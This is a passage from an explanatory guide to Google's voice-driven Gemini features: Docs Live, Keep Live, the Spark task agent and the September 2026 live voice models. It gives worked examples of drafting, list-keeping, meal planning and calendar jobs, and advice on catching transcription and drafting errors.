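Users can check a gate number from Gmail Live against the original email. Docs Live and Keep Live work from speech, so unless users wrote notes first or made a recording, they have to check the result against what they remember saying. Some moments in a session are better for this than others.

### A Docs Live session in order

Google designed Docs Live for people who need to start a document on a phone, such as right after a meeting or while travelling. HelenTech lists progress reports, client proposals, event plans and speaking notes among the suggested uses.

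Google advises naming the kind of document first, which helps the model choose a structure. *Google brings voice-first 'Live' capabilities to Gmail, Google Docs, and Keep* (Payne, 2026) gives an executive summary, a client pitch and meeting takeaways as examples. The kind of document also affects how much the model has to add. A meeting summary needs only what people said and decided, but a pitch needs benefits, a price and a next step. If the speaker doesn't mention these, the model has to look for them, leave a gap or make something up. Naming the reader and the length also helps, as in "a one-page plan for the committee".

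The user then talks, giving instructions and material in any order. A copy of a PCWorld article on longform.social quotes the opening of Google's May demonstration, in which the speaker has just remembered a career-day talk due the next day and says "I'm not really sure where to start". The model has to separate instructions, such as the request for a résumé from Drive, from material for the talk, such as the speaker's job as a software engineer. Speakers can make this easier by saying "this is an instruction" or "don't put this in the document" when the difference might be unclear.

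The next choice is which sources Gemini can use: Gmail, Drive, Chat and the web. Engadget mentions permission only for Drive and Chat, so anyone who wants to keep their inbox out of the draft should say so at the start.

Each source can improve a draft but also introduce its own kind of error. Gmail is good for dates and agreed prices, but an old email may contain a price that has since changed. Drive often holds several versions of the same file. People use Chat for half-formed suggestions, which can look like decisions once they appear in a draft. The web can provide background, such as the usual cost of hiring a hall, but it may not apply to the hall in question. With no sources, the draft contains only the user's points and whatever the model adds from its general knowledge.

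Users can also limit the sources Gemini uses by saying so in the request. Google's instructions for Gemini in Docs on a computer include a sample request for a paragraph "using only information from the web". The same approach may work in Docs Live, where "use only what I've told you" would be a sensible instruction for a first draft.

Before it writes the document, Docs Live shows a recap of the information it has gathered, 9to5Google reported. This is the best time to correct a fact, because it might appear in several places in the finished draft. Names, dates, amounts and anything still undecided deserve the most attention. The draft can contain errors even if the recap is correct, because the model turns short points into sentences and may add connections between them.

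After that, the user can ask for changes to the content, format or tone. A narrow request such as "change the start time to seven" should affect one line. But "make it more persuasive" can lead the model to rewrite every sentence, and "we hope to finish by May" may become "we will finish by May". After changing the tone, the user needs to reread the whole document.

### Telling your own points from added material

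A finished draft mixes what the user said, what the model retrieved and what the model added. Droid Life's *Google Docs and Keep get live talking experiences too* (2026) notes that Docs Live can also offer ideas on the subject of a speech. Such ideas are useful in brainstorming, but if one appears in a proposal, the client may read it as a promise.

One of Google's sample requests for Gemini's typed drafting tool asks for a babysitter's instructions covering schedules, favourite snacks, emergency contacts and allergies, but doesn't include any allergies or phone numbers. If the model has no file with the answers, it should leave blanks to fill in. An invented line such as "no known allergies" would be plausible but dangerous.

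Drafting in two stages is the most reliable way to see where each part of the text came from. The user first asks for a draft with no outside sources and saves a copy, then allows one source and asks Docs Live to add what is missing. Anything that appears only in the second version needs checking. For a short document, it is quicker to ask Docs Live to put retrieved facts in a separate section, with the name of the file or email beside each one.

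Google's typed drafting tool has a Sources option that shows what Gemini used. Kim doesn't mention an equivalent in Docs Live. Users can ask aloud where a sentence came from, but the model may get that wrong too, so the answer is only useful if it leads to a file or email they can open.

### Notes and lists in Keep Live

Keep Live produces shorter results than Docs Live and often edits existing lists. A preview of the new notes appears inside the app after a few seconds. One session can produce several notes. In September, Droid Life gave the example of a recipe saved in one note and its ingredients in a separate shopping list.

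Android Authority's *You can now talk your way through Gmail, Docs, and Keep* (2026) compares Keep Live with Rambler, Google's voice input tool. Rambler turns rambling speech into polished text, whereas Keep Live also organizes the text into notes and lists.

If a user who already has a grocery list mentions needing bananas, Keep Live adds them to that list. Payne notes that it doesn't create a duplicate. To do this, the model has to classify bananas as groceries, find the right list and leave the other items unchanged. Users can also ask it to check off items they have bought.

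The request "Ingredients for pesto pasta" doesn't name any ingredients, so the model has to supply basil, garlic, pine nuts, hard cheese, olive oil and pasta from what it learned in training. It can't account for oil already in the cupboard or a guest's nut allergy unless the user mentions them. Keep has a similar feature for typed prompts, "Help me create a list", and Google suggests prompts such as "Packing list for a camping trip with 2 kids in summer". Such lists are good reminders of things the user might have forgotten, but the user still has to remove what they don't need. A meal plan for the whole week is a longer job, better suited to Spark.

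Android Authority's *Google's chatty Keep Live and Gmail Live interfaces make first appearance* (2026) describes an unreleased version of Keep Live that its writers got working in June by modifying the app. It had buttons to mute the microphone, send the instructions, and cancel before Keep saved anything. It sent reminders to Google Tasks, so users who can't find a reminder in Keep may find it there.

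To reverse a wrong edit later, users can open the note on a computer and click Undo, according to Google's *Create or edit a note*. Google also offers version history for notes, which is more useful if users notice the mistake days later.

### The same 300 words in three tools

The example below is illustrative. The speech and all three results are invented, based on how the tools are meant to work and the errors they could plausibly make. Someone organising a fundraising supper speaks these 300 words into a phone:

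> Okay, I want a one-page plan for the library roof supper that I can send to the committee. It's on Friday the twelfth, no, sorry, Saturday the thirteenth of March, in the village hall, assuming Siobhan can get it, because she hasn't heard back yet. Last year we had about sixty people, and it rained, and we only made four hundred pounds. This year I'd like to charge fifteen a head instead of ten. I think most people would pay that, but Martin wasn't sure, and he knows the older members better than I do. Oh, and we're doing vegetable chilli, so put the ingredients for that on a new list, for sixty. Somebody has a nut allergy, I think it's Priya's son, so I need to check before we buy anything. We also need rice, bread rolls and something for pudding, maybe fruit. Tom's band might play, but they can't start until eight. Put the raffle at the start, while people are arriving. No, that's silly,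 they won't have bought tickets. Put it just before the band, then. We need six helpers and so far I've got four: me, Martin, Priya and Siobhan. Oh, and we've run out of dishwasher tablets at home, so put those on my shopping list. I've already bought the bin bags, so tick those off. Dev did the posters last time and they were lovely, but they went up late, so I'd like them up by the end of February. I haven't asked Dev yet. The food budget is two hundred and fifty, which feels tight, but I don't want to go over it without asking everyone. Remind me to ring the hall on Monday if Siobhan hasn't heard. Oh, and we've raised about half the money for the roof, so say that near the top.

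| Subject | Plain dictation | Docs Live | Keep Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Both dates, with "no, sorry" between them | 13 March | 13 March |
| Hall | The full sentence, with Siobhan as "Shavon" | "Venue: village hall" | "Village hall (Siobhan to confirm)" |
| Last year's takings | Everything the organiser said | "Rain limited last year's takings to £400" | Left out |
| Ticket price | "fifty a head instead of ten" | "£15, which most members support" | "£15 a head?" |
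| Raffle | Both positions and the change of mind | "7.45 p.m., before the band" | "Raffle before the band" |
| Chilli | "the ingredients for that" | "Vegetable chilli for 60" | Beans, tomatoes, onions, peppers and spices, with quantities |
| Household items | In the middle of the supper plan | Left out | Tablets on the supper list; bin bags ticked off the home list |
| Roof fund | In the last sentence | In the first paragraph | Left out |

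Dictation records everything in the order it was spoken, including false starts. On a computer, the web browser turns the speech into text and sends it to Docs, according to Google's *Type and edit with your voice*. Tom's Guide advises users to say "comma" and "new paragraph" while dictating, which few people would manage while thinking aloud. The organiser gets a record that is accurate except for two wrong words, but still has to write the plan.

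Docs Live produces a plan of about 180 words that the organiser could almost send. It uses the corrected date, moves the roof fund to the top and omits the dishwasher tablets, which the committee doesn't need to know about. But it makes four mistakes. It leaves out the doubt about the hall, blames the rain for last year's takings, presents a guess about the price as something members support and adds a made-up time for the raffle.

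Keep Live creates a note about the supper, a list of ingredients and a reminder to ring the hall, without attempting a plan. It records more of what the organiser was unsure about than Docs Live does. The model estimated the quantities for 60 people itself, so the organiser should compare them with a recipe and the £250 budget. The tablets are on the wrong list because the model added them to the one it had just made.

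### How much time speaking saves

*Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages on Touchscreen Phones* (Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory study in which people entered short set messages on an iPhone, using either its keyboard or Baidu's Deep Speech 2 speech recognition. In English they averaged 153 words a minute by speech and 52 by keyboard, including time spent on corrections. Speech left slightly more errors in the finished text.

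Most people type more slowly than that. In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019), about 37,000 volunteers took an online typing test on their own phones and averaged 36 words a minute.

At these speeds, the organiser would need about two minutes to speak the 300 words and about five minutes to type the 180-word plan at 36 words a minute. Typing all 300 words would take more than eight minutes, but that comparison is less fair because nobody would type out the false starts and the mention of dishwasher tablets.

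Checking the draft reduces the gap further. Suppose the organiser spends 30 seconds on the recap, waits 20 seconds for the draft, reads it in 45 seconds and takes 20 seconds to correct each of the four mistakes. Docs Live takes about 4 minutes 55 seconds in total. Typing the plan takes about 6 minutes, including the same reading time and 20 seconds to fix typing errors. Docs Live saves a little over a minute, and opening a single email to check a retrieved fact could take that long. Someone who types 52 words a minute would finish about 20 seconds sooner by typing.

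These estimates leave out thinking time, because the people in both studies were copying text rather than composing it. Docs Live lets people start before they know what order to put things in. This helps less if they already know what to write, but someone who would otherwise stare at a blank page for ten minutes could save much more time than estimated.

Whether voice is useful in Keep depends mostly on the length of the note. Typing "bananas" into an open list takes a few seconds, and starting a voice session could take longer. Keep Live is more useful for adding a dozen items on different subjects, or when the user's hands are covered in flour.

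### Common mistakes and how to catch them

Lost qualifications are probably the hardest errors to notice, because the draft reads better without them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when prompted for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing an overly broad claim as summaries written by people. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, and a scientific paper is very different from someone thinking aloud. But summarizing a paper and drafting from speech both require a model to shorten a text full of words like "may" and "about", which are easy to cut.

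A simple precaution is to ask for a section headed "To confirm". In the example, the hall, the band, the allergy and Dev's posters all belong there. The organiser can count the items to see whether one is missing, which is easier than noticing that a paragraph has lost a "probably".

Invented causal links usually appear around words such as "because", "so" and "as a result". People thinking aloud mention facts together without meaning that one caused the other, and a model writing connected prose may add a cause. When reviewing a draft, the user can check at each of these words whether they made that connection.

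The best way to check names and figures is against a few notes written before the session. "Fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike, so it helps to say "fifteen, one five". Spelling a name aloud may also work, but typing it once in the finished document is more reliable. Access to email can help the model spell a name like "Siobhan" correctly, though it might find another person with the same first name but a different surname.

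Users can avoid most edits to the wrong list by giving each list a distinct title and saying it in full, as in "add dishwasher tablets to Home Shopping". "My list" is ambiguous when the user has several. Mistakes on shared lists matter more because another person may act on them before the owner notices, for example by not buying milk that Keep Live wrongly ticked off.

Published tests give little idea of how often any of this happens. Android Authority's writers did not report how accurately the June version of Keep Live sorted their speech. The Tom's Guide article on Docs Live gives instructions for voice typing instead. Engadget and Payne explain what the features are for but don't report trying them. A new user can learn more by writing down five names and five figures from a subject they know well, talking about it, and counting how many appear correctly in the draft or note.

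### Accents and speech impairments

The speed comparison holds only if the system understands the speaker, and researchers have repeatedly found that accuracy depends on who is speaking. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the United States. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, which points to pronunciation and rhythm as the cause rather than vocabulary or grammar.

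Graham and Roll (2024), in *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR*, found that Whisper, a newer speech recognition model, was more accurate with American English than with British or Australian English, and with native accents than with non-native ones. It was also more accurate when people read aloud than when they were in conversation. Docs Live and Keep Live invite users to ramble, which is closer to conversation than to reading aloud.

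Speech systems may also treat a pause by someone who stutters as the end of a request. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 61 people who stutter, many of whom said that speech systems cut them off or misunderstood them. The researchers then tested a consumer speech system, and several changes to it, on recordings from 91 people who stutter. The changes reduced the share of wrong words from 25.4% to 9.9% and cut-offs by 79%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from how developers had set up the system, which they could change. The send button in the June version of Keep Live might also help, if it lets speakers decide when they have finished.

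Long pauses can also lead a system to add words. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Careless Whisper* that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. This happened more often with speakers who had aphasia, a language disorder that commonly follows a stroke. Their recordings also contained more silence.

All four studies tested systems older than the models Google released in September 2026, and the gaps may have narrowed since. Kim's launch post doesn't give accuracy figures for different groups of speakers. A model that composes text could help these speakers by using context to correct "Shavon" to the "Siobhan" in the user's email, or it could hurt them by writing a convincing sentence around a misrecognized word.

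A stroke or cerebral palsy can affect both speech and hand movement, so some of the people whom speech systems understand least also have the most to gain from them. Someone who types ten words a minute would need 18 minutes to type the 180-word supper plan. Even if Docs Live took that person twice as long as it took the organiser, with twice as many corrections, it would still save about eight minutes. A short trial with familiar names and numbers would show whether the errors are few enough to make Docs Live worthwhile.

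## Handing longer jobs to Spark in Docs, Sheets and Drive

Docs Live and Keep Live produce their results while the user waits. Spark does most of its work after the conversation ends, so the user has fewer chances to catch mistakes as they happen and more reason to describe the job well at the start.

### What Spark is and where it runs

Spark divides the user's goal into steps, makes the tool calls for each step, reads the results and chooses what to do next. *Gemini Spark (Now Called Task)* (2026), by the consultancy INSIDEA, quotes Google's launch post, which named Gemini 3.5 as the underlying model. The free version now uses the newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen, according to Technopolis News' *Google widens Gemini Tasks access on its new Hydrogen model* (2026).

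In October Google moved Spark to the home screen of the Gemini app, under a button labelled "Task", as Kerns (2026) reported in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*. Google now calls it "Tasks in Gemini" on its product page but still uses the name Spark on several help pages. The new name is easy to confuse with Google Tasks, a separate to-do list app that Spark can read and edit.

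On 17 November, Google made Spark free for adults in the United States, Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and India, as Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you*. Typed jobs there no longer need AI Pro. Starting a job by voice did need Pro, according to Joshi's August post, and free users can try it to see whether that still applies.

Spark runs on Google's servers, so a job can continue when the phone is locked or the laptop is closed, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026). But jobs that use Chrome on the user's own computer need that computer to stay awake. If it doesn't, Spark may switch to a remote browser, which stops at any page that requires a sign-in until the user takes over.

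Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether scheduled Spark jobs run while the user's device is off. *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* states that Spark keeps working, but *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* states that schedules won't run. The second statement may refer to jobs that need the user's computer. Before relying on an overnight job, users can test this by scheduling a trivial one, such as creating a one-line document, and turning the device off.

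In Workspace, Spark can use Gmail, Calendar, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Drive, Keep and Google Tasks. It can also use Contacts, Photos, YouTube, Maps and other Google services, and more than 50 outside apps such as Instacart. These connections are off until the user turns them on, according to Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini*.

### How Gemini Live passes on a job

Gemini Live can detect a complex request and start a Spark job without being asked. If it doesn't, the user can say "start a task", according to INSIDEA, which checked its guide against Google's help pages in October. INSIDEA doesn't define "complex" in the guide. Joshi's examples all end in a new document, several calendar entries or a plan that needs weekly updates, so requests like these are the most likely to trigger Spark.

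Users may want to check that the job has started, because Gemini Live could answer a request for a meal plan by reading one aloud instead of starting a Spark job, and then nothing would continue after the conversation. A Spark job should appear among the user's chats, and the "Scheduled" page in the app's menu also lists current and past jobs.

Gemini Live organises what the user said and passes the result to Spark (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini Live is learning to walk the walk after talking the talk*), so some details may get lost. If the user mentions a nut allergy in the first minute and asks for a meal plan in the fifth, the allergy may not reach Spark. The user may notice the omission by asking Gemini Live, "What exactly did you tell Spark to do?", but the job's own thread is a better place to check.

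### Following, correcting and stopping a job

Each job has a thread where the user can add or change instructions at any time. Tapping End in Gemini Live switches the same conversation to text, which makes it easier to correct a name or number.

On a computer, the thread also has a work panel. "Progress" lists the finished, current and planned steps, "Files" links to everything Spark has read or changed, and "Schedules" shows any repeated runs. Anyone who starts an important job by phone may want to open this panel later, because a finished document doesn't show which files Spark used.

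Spark sends a notification when it needs the user's input. Since 13 July these notifications have included more detail, but the phone stays silent if the user has the thread open in the web app, according to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026).

To stop a job, the user selects "Stop response" in the thread. The user can also take control of the browser if Spark is using one. Google's instructions for pausing apply to schedules. The user opens the "More" menu beside the schedule and chooses Pause, then Resume to restart it.

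Stopping a job doesn't reverse the steps Spark has already completed. To undo a step, the user follows the link in Spark's confirmation message and reverses the change in Docs, Calendar or whichever app it affected. If the user stops a job after Spark has created six of ten calendar entries, they may have to delete those six by hand.

### Approvals and limits

The table combines the rules in Google's help pages.

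| Action | Does Spark ask first? |
|---|---|
| Send an email or other message | Yes |
| Buy something or submit a web form | Yes |
| Sign in to a website with a Google account | Yes |
| Browse the web for a job | Yes, before browsing starts |
| Edit a shared document, spreadsheet or presentation | Yes |
| Change many entries in a private Google Tasks list | It may not |
| Edit a private document, delete a Drive file or add a calendar entry | Unclear |

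The last row is unclear because Google lists "modifying your data" among the actions that need confirmation, which could cover all three, but its separate rule for Docs, Sheets and Slides mentions only shared files. Google also says Spark is "designed to" ask, and warns that its safeguards can't prevent every unwanted action. A user who wants to approve each change should say so in the request.

In July, Google's *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* described Spark handing payments back to the user. Steele (2026) reports in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* that since November Spark has been able to complete purchases itself, within a budget the user sets, but still needs approval before it shares payment details or private account information.

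A user can have up to 15 jobs running at once and 50 active schedules. Google also limits overall usage, and more expensive plans have higher limits. Google measures usage by computing work, so a complex job uses more of the limit than a simple one. If a scheduled job is due when the user has reached the usage limit or already has 15 jobs running, it doesn't run.

### Turning a spoken brainstorm into an outline

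In Joshi's first example, a person thinks aloud on the move, then sits down to work and finds an outline in Google Docs. Docs Live can also start from unstructured speech, but it shows a recap before writing. With Spark, the document may be finished before the user sees how it interpreted their ideas.

Suppose someone walking home wants to start a tool library, where neighbours can borrow drills and ladders. The person mentions a dry cellar at the church, insurance, a possible £10 deposit, who pays for broken tools, Saturday opening hours and a neighbour called Femi who has carpentry tools. Near the end, they add that workshops might be fun "in a year or so".

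Google doesn't describe how Spark groups ideas. A sensible outline would put the deposit, insurance and repairs under "Money", the cellar and opening hours under "Running the library", and Femi under "People to ask". The workshops are harder to place. Spark could give them a main heading, which would make a passing thought look like part of the launch, or it could drop them.

The outline can also include Gemini's own suggestions. If Gemini suggests a booking app and the person answers "hmm, maybe", the outline may list "Build a booking app" beside the person's ideas.

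Most of these problems are easier to prevent at the start than to fix afterwards. A good opening would be:

> I'm going to think aloud about a tool library. When I say "that's everything", start a task to outline what I said in a new Google Doc called "Tool library outline", in my Projects folder. Use no more than five headings. Put open questions and ideas for later in their own sections, and leave out your own suggestions unless I agreed to them.

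This gives Spark a clear starting point and a place for ideas that don't fit the main headings. Naming the document and folder makes the file easier to find. If it isn't where the user expected, the "Files" list in the work panel should link to it.

The user can check the outline against the transcript that Gemini Live leaves in the chat. Searching the transcript for "maybe", "not sure" and "later" is a quick way to find ideas that Spark might have presented as decisions.

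### Planning a week of dinners

Google's demonstration request is for a week of vegetarian, high-protein dinners, including "that one recipe I recently saved", and a list of the ingredients. Oberoi reports that Spark puts the meal plan and grocery list in a Google Doc. The example below adds numbers to show what the job involves. The recipes and results are invented, and the protein figures are typical values from food packets.

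The user asks for seven dinners for four people, with at least 25 g of protein per person. The user also lists what is in the kitchen: 200 g of red lentils, three tins of tomatoes, two onions, 50 g of cheddar and 1 kg of rice. Spark can't check the kitchen, so the user has to provide this list or store it in a file or Keep note that Spark can read.

#### Finding and scaling the recipes

Spark can search Drive, read files, check details such as dates and view recent documents. But "recently saved" could mean the recipe the user created on Sunday or an older one that someone corrected on Monday. The user wants Sunday's red lentil dal, and the easiest way to avoid a mix-up is to say its title.

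The saved recipes serve different numbers of people. To make each one serve four, Spark divides four by the number the recipe serves and multiplies every ingredient by the result.

| Day | Dinner | Recipe serves | Multiply by | Protein per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Red lentil dal with rice and yoghurt | 2 | 2 | 32 g |
| Tuesday | Tofu and broccoli noodles | 4 | 1 | 34 g |
| Wednesday | Chickpea and paneer curry with rice | 2 | 2 | 29 g |
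| Thursday | Red lentil ragù with pasta and cheddar | 6 | 2/3 | 31 g |
| Friday | Black bean tacos with cheddar | 4 | 1 | 28 g |
| Saturday | Spinach and feta frittata with bread | 6 | 2/3 | 32 g |
| Sunday | Red lentil soup with cheese on toast | 4 | 1 | 30 g |

Cooking times don't increase in proportion to the ingredients. Twice as much dal needs a bigger pan and only somewhat longer on the stove. To make the saved ragù recipe vegetarian, Spark should also replace any Parmesan, which is made with rennet from calves' stomachs.

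#### Writing the grocery list

Next, Spark has to combine ingredients that appear in several recipes and subtract what the user already has. These are five of the entries:

| Ingredient | Amounts after scaling | Total | At home | To buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lentils | 300 g Monday, 200 g Thursday, 250 g Sunday | 750 g | 200 g | 550 g, so two 500 g bags |
| Tinned tomatoes | 1 Wednesday, 2 Thursday, 2 Sunday | 5 tins | 3 tins | 2 tins |
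| Onions | 2 Monday, 1 each Wednesday to Friday except Tuesday's noodles, 2 Sunday | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Cheddar | 100 g Thursday, 150 g Friday, 120 g Sunday | 370 g | 50 g | 320 g, so one 350 g block |
| Rice | 300 g Monday, 300 g Wednesday | 600 g | 1 kg | None |

The way recipes word ingredients can cause mistakes here. One recipe may list "a tin of tomatoes" and another "400 g chopped tomatoes", which are probably the same thing. "Onions" and "spring onions" are different, so Spark shouldn't add them together.

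#### Checking the lentils and Monday's protein

The lentils are a good ingredient to check because they appear in three recipes of different sizes. The dal recipe uses 150 g for two people, so four people need 300 g. The ragù uses 300 g for six, so four need 200 g. The soup already serves four and uses 250 g. The total is 750 g, and subtracting the 200 g at home leaves 550 g.

If Spark didn't scale the recipes, it would add 150, 300 and 250 g to get 700 g, subtract 200 g and put 500 g on the list. That is exactly one bag, so the answer would look convincing. The cook would find out on Sunday that they were 50 g short.

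Monday's dinner contains 300 g of dry lentils at about 24 g of protein per 100 g, 300 g of dry rice at 7 g and 400 g of Greek yoghurt at 9 g:

(3 × 24) + (3 × 7) + (4 × 9) = 72 + 21 + 36 = 129 g

Divided by four, that is about 32 g per person, which matches the plan. The most likely mistake is confusing dry and cooked weights. Cooked lentils have only about 9 g of protein per 100 g because they have absorbed water. Using that figure for the dry weight would give 21 g per person, so Spark might reject a dinner that meets the target.

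#### Repeating the plan every week

Joshi suggests asking Gemini to maintain the meal plan from week to week. The cupboard figures would then need updating. After buying two bags and cooking all three lentil dishes, the family would have 450 g of lentils left. If Spark still used the original 200 g, it would put too many lentils on the next list. The family could ask Spark to check a "Cupboard" document before each run, but someone would have to keep that document up to date.

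The user can also ask Spark to put the grocery list in Keep, which is handier in a shop. Google lists finding and creating notes among Spark's actions in Keep, but not editing them, so each week's list may be a new note.

### Adding emailed events to a family calendar

Joshi's example of the parent making coffee ends with Spark adding emailed invitations to the family calendar, with driving times. To do this, it has to find the invitations, read the date, time and place in each, choose the right calendar and work out the driving times. Maps is among the services it can use.

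The request leaves three details open. "Family calendar" might be the name of a shared calendar or a description of the parent's own. The drive could start from home or from work. Spark could put the driving time in the event's description, where it is easy to miss, or create a separate entry that blocks out the travel time.

Suppose a football match starts at 10:00 on Saturday, the coach wants players there at 9:45 and the drive takes 25 minutes. The family should leave at 9:20. If Spark counted back from kick-off instead, the calendar would show a 9:35 departure and the family would arrive 15 minutes late.

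A clearer request would be: "Add the match and the school concert to the calendar called Family. Before each one, add a separate entry for the drive from home, so we get there by the arrival time in the email. Don't reply to the invitations." The last sentence matters because Spark can also respond to invitations in Calendar.

The parent should then open one entry and compare its date, arrival time and address with the email. A driving time calculated on Tuesday may be too short for Saturday's traffic. If the club later changes the venue, the entry will stay wrong unless the parent updates it or asks Spark to watch for emails about the match.

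Spark can also work from attached files instead of emails. In one of Google's examples, the user attaches football and school schedules and asks for a family calendar. This suits a parent who has the whole term's dates in one file and doesn't want Spark to search the inbox.

### Working with Sheets and Drive by voice

Joshi gives no spoken example of creating a spreadsheet or organising files in Drive, but Google lists the actions Spark supports in both apps. In Sheets, Spark can create, format and edit spreadsheets with tables and formulas, and read comments. In Drive, it can search for, read, rename and delete files.

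A spoken request for a spreadsheet works best if it describes the rows and columns. "Make a spreadsheet of the quotes in my Kitchen folder, with one row for each builder and columns for price, start date and what's included" is clearer than "compare the kitchen quotes". The user can then check one row against the original quote and confirm that there are as many rows as quotes.

Sheets is also better than Docs for jobs with a lot of arithmetic, because the user can ask for formulas. In the meal plan, a cell could multiply 300 g of lentils by four and divide by six. The user could click on the cell to check whether Spark had scaled the recipe, but wouldn't be able to see how Spark had calculated a figure in a document.

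Google doesn't give a size limit for these spreadsheets or explain how Spark checks its formulas. Google's list of what Spark can do in Drive doesn't include moving files between folders or changing who can see them, so asking it to "tidy up my Drive" may lead to a lot of renaming and deleting. Drive normally keeps deleted files in its trash for 30 days, but it is safer to ask Spark for a list of suggested deletions and delete the files by hand.

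### What testers have found

WIRED tested Spark around the time of its beta release by asking it to plan a birthday party. According to AI Directory's summary, Spark found a karaoke reservation in the tester's email and calendar, then wrote a plan of several pages with a suggested guest list, nearby restaurants and draft invitations. But it didn't recognise that the tester's boyfriend was the most important guest, Rogers writes in *Google's Gemini Spark AI Agent Plans a Birthday Party*.

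The search for the reservation had a clear answer, but an inbox may not show who matters most to its owner, especially if they mostly talk in person or by text. A user can avoid this mistake by naming the people who must be on the list.

The WIRED test took place before Gemini Live could start Spark jobs, so it doesn't show how well the spoken handover works. It also predates the newer model in the free version. *Forget asking Gemini how to do something* (Schwartz, 2026), a more recent TechRadar piece, is favourable about the November version.

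Woodward, the Google vice president who announced that version, has described using it to book a car service. Steele reports that Spark called two dealerships and found an appointment that fitted Woodward's calendar. Spark identified itself as AI on the calls, and businesses can opt out of receiving them. This account comes from Google, and one successful booking doesn't show how often such calls fail.

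### How long jobs go wrong

A vague goal leaves Spark too many choices. "Sort out dinners" doesn't specify how many people are eating, which days to cover or whether to buy anything. Spark may guess reasonably at each of these and still produce a plan nobody can use. Adding "Tell me your plan and wait for my approval" to the request lets the user check these guesses before Spark starts. The user can also read the planned steps under "Progress".

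It is harder to notice when Spark has used the wrong file, because the result may be well written and correct for that file. For example, a budget based on last year's spreadsheet will still add up. The user should open the "Files" list and check the title and date of every file that supplied an important number. Asking Spark to put the file names at the top of the document lets the user check them on a phone too.

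Schedules can keep running after they are no longer needed. A parent who asks for a summary of football emails every Friday may still get one after the season ends, and the schedule will count towards the limit of 50 active schedules. Including an end date in the request helps, as does checking the "Scheduled" page once a month. Turning Spark off only pauses schedules, and turning it back on restarts them. Deleting a job's thread also deletes its schedules.

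Spark also keeps a schedule in the time zone where the user created it, so a 7 a.m. summary set up in New York arrives at 4 a.m. in Los Angeles. Someone who moves has to ask Spark to change the time zone. Tasks run only at approximately the scheduled time, and Google warns against relying on Spark for urgent jobs such as buying tickets the moment they go on sale.

The most serious risk of an unattended job is an unnoticed error, because later steps may build on it. If Spark gets the date of a school trip wrong, it may also plan the packed lunch and the drive for the wrong day. Google advises against scheduling sensitive jobs because users who are offline may be unable to stop an unwanted action.

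The "Run now" option in the schedule's menu lets the user watch a full run before leaving Spark to repeat it. For the first few weeks, Spark can prepare drafts and suggest calendar changes for the user to approve. Each run should end with a short report of what Spark changed, which files it used and what it couldn't find. If the club sent five matches and the report lists only four, the user can check the inbox for the missing one.

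## The September 2026 voice model and how often it completes tasks

Every spoken request, including one that ends up with Spark, first goes through a voice model. If the model interprets "fifteen" as "fifty" or loses half of the request, every later step builds on that mistake. Google introduced a new voice model in September 2026, and published test results give some idea of how often it completes a whole task correctly.

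### How a live dialogue model works

The older way to build a voice assistant, called a cascaded system, is to chain three programs together. Speech recognition turns the recording into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. The delays of the three programs add up, and the language model receives only the text, so "Fine, delete it" looks the same whether the speaker sounded certain or hesitant. If the speech recognition writes "Shavon" for "Siobhan", the language model can't check the recording.

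A live dialogue model processes sound directly and replies in sound. In the version Google offers to developers, an app continuously streams audio to Google's server, which detects when someone starts and stops speaking. By default, the server treats about 800 milliseconds of silence as the end of the user's turn, according to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*. A much shorter wait would split a sentence into fragments when the speaker paused to think, and the model would lose the connection between them. Waiting two seconds would make every reply feel slow. Developers can change this setting, so Gmail Live may not use the default.

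The model replies only in audio, and the text on the screen comes from a separate transcription feature. A transcript can therefore be correct even when the model misunderstood the request. The email or calendar entry is better evidence of what the model did.

Live dialogue models aren't always better than cascaded systems at completing tasks. In August, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had people carry out tasks by talking to different voice systems. Its *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) reported that a cascaded system from ElevenLabs succeeded in 90.5% of conversations. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Google's live dialogue model at the time, succeeded in 74.6% at its fastest setting, but people liked talking to it most.

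### What Extended Thinking adds

Google released two models on 15 September. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* recommends Gemini 3.8 Live for large numbers of conversations at low cost, and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking for difficult jobs with several steps.

A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and in a spoken conversation a long silence can sound like a dropped call. Extended Thinking starts talking while it is still working, using phrases such as "let me check", according to TuttoAndroid's *Google alza l'asticella sull'IA conversazionale con Gemini 3.8 Live* (2026). Developers can set its reasoning level to low, medium or high. Gemini 3.8 Live also reasons, but its level can't be adjusted.

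Both models can also keep talking during a tool call. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live couldn't start its reply until the program it had called returned a result. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* gives the example of a flight booking, where the conversation continues while the booking program runs and the model confirms the flight once the program has finished. Similarly, a parent could ask about the weather while Gemini Live searches for the school's emails.

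This makes it harder to tell when an action is complete. "I'm archiving those now" means only that the model has sent the request, so the user needs to wait for a confirmation or ask for one.

When someone talks over the model, Google's server discards the rest of the reply and any pending tool calls, according to the developer guide. If the apps work the same way, a parent who cuts in with "and star the one from the plumber" could cancel the archiving they had just asked for. It is safer to let the model finish its sentence before adding a request.

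Google also announced that the models could recognise 97 languages and switch between them during a conversation, and its developer guide now lists 99. That doesn't lift the language limits on Gmail Live and Docs Live.

### Which products use the new model

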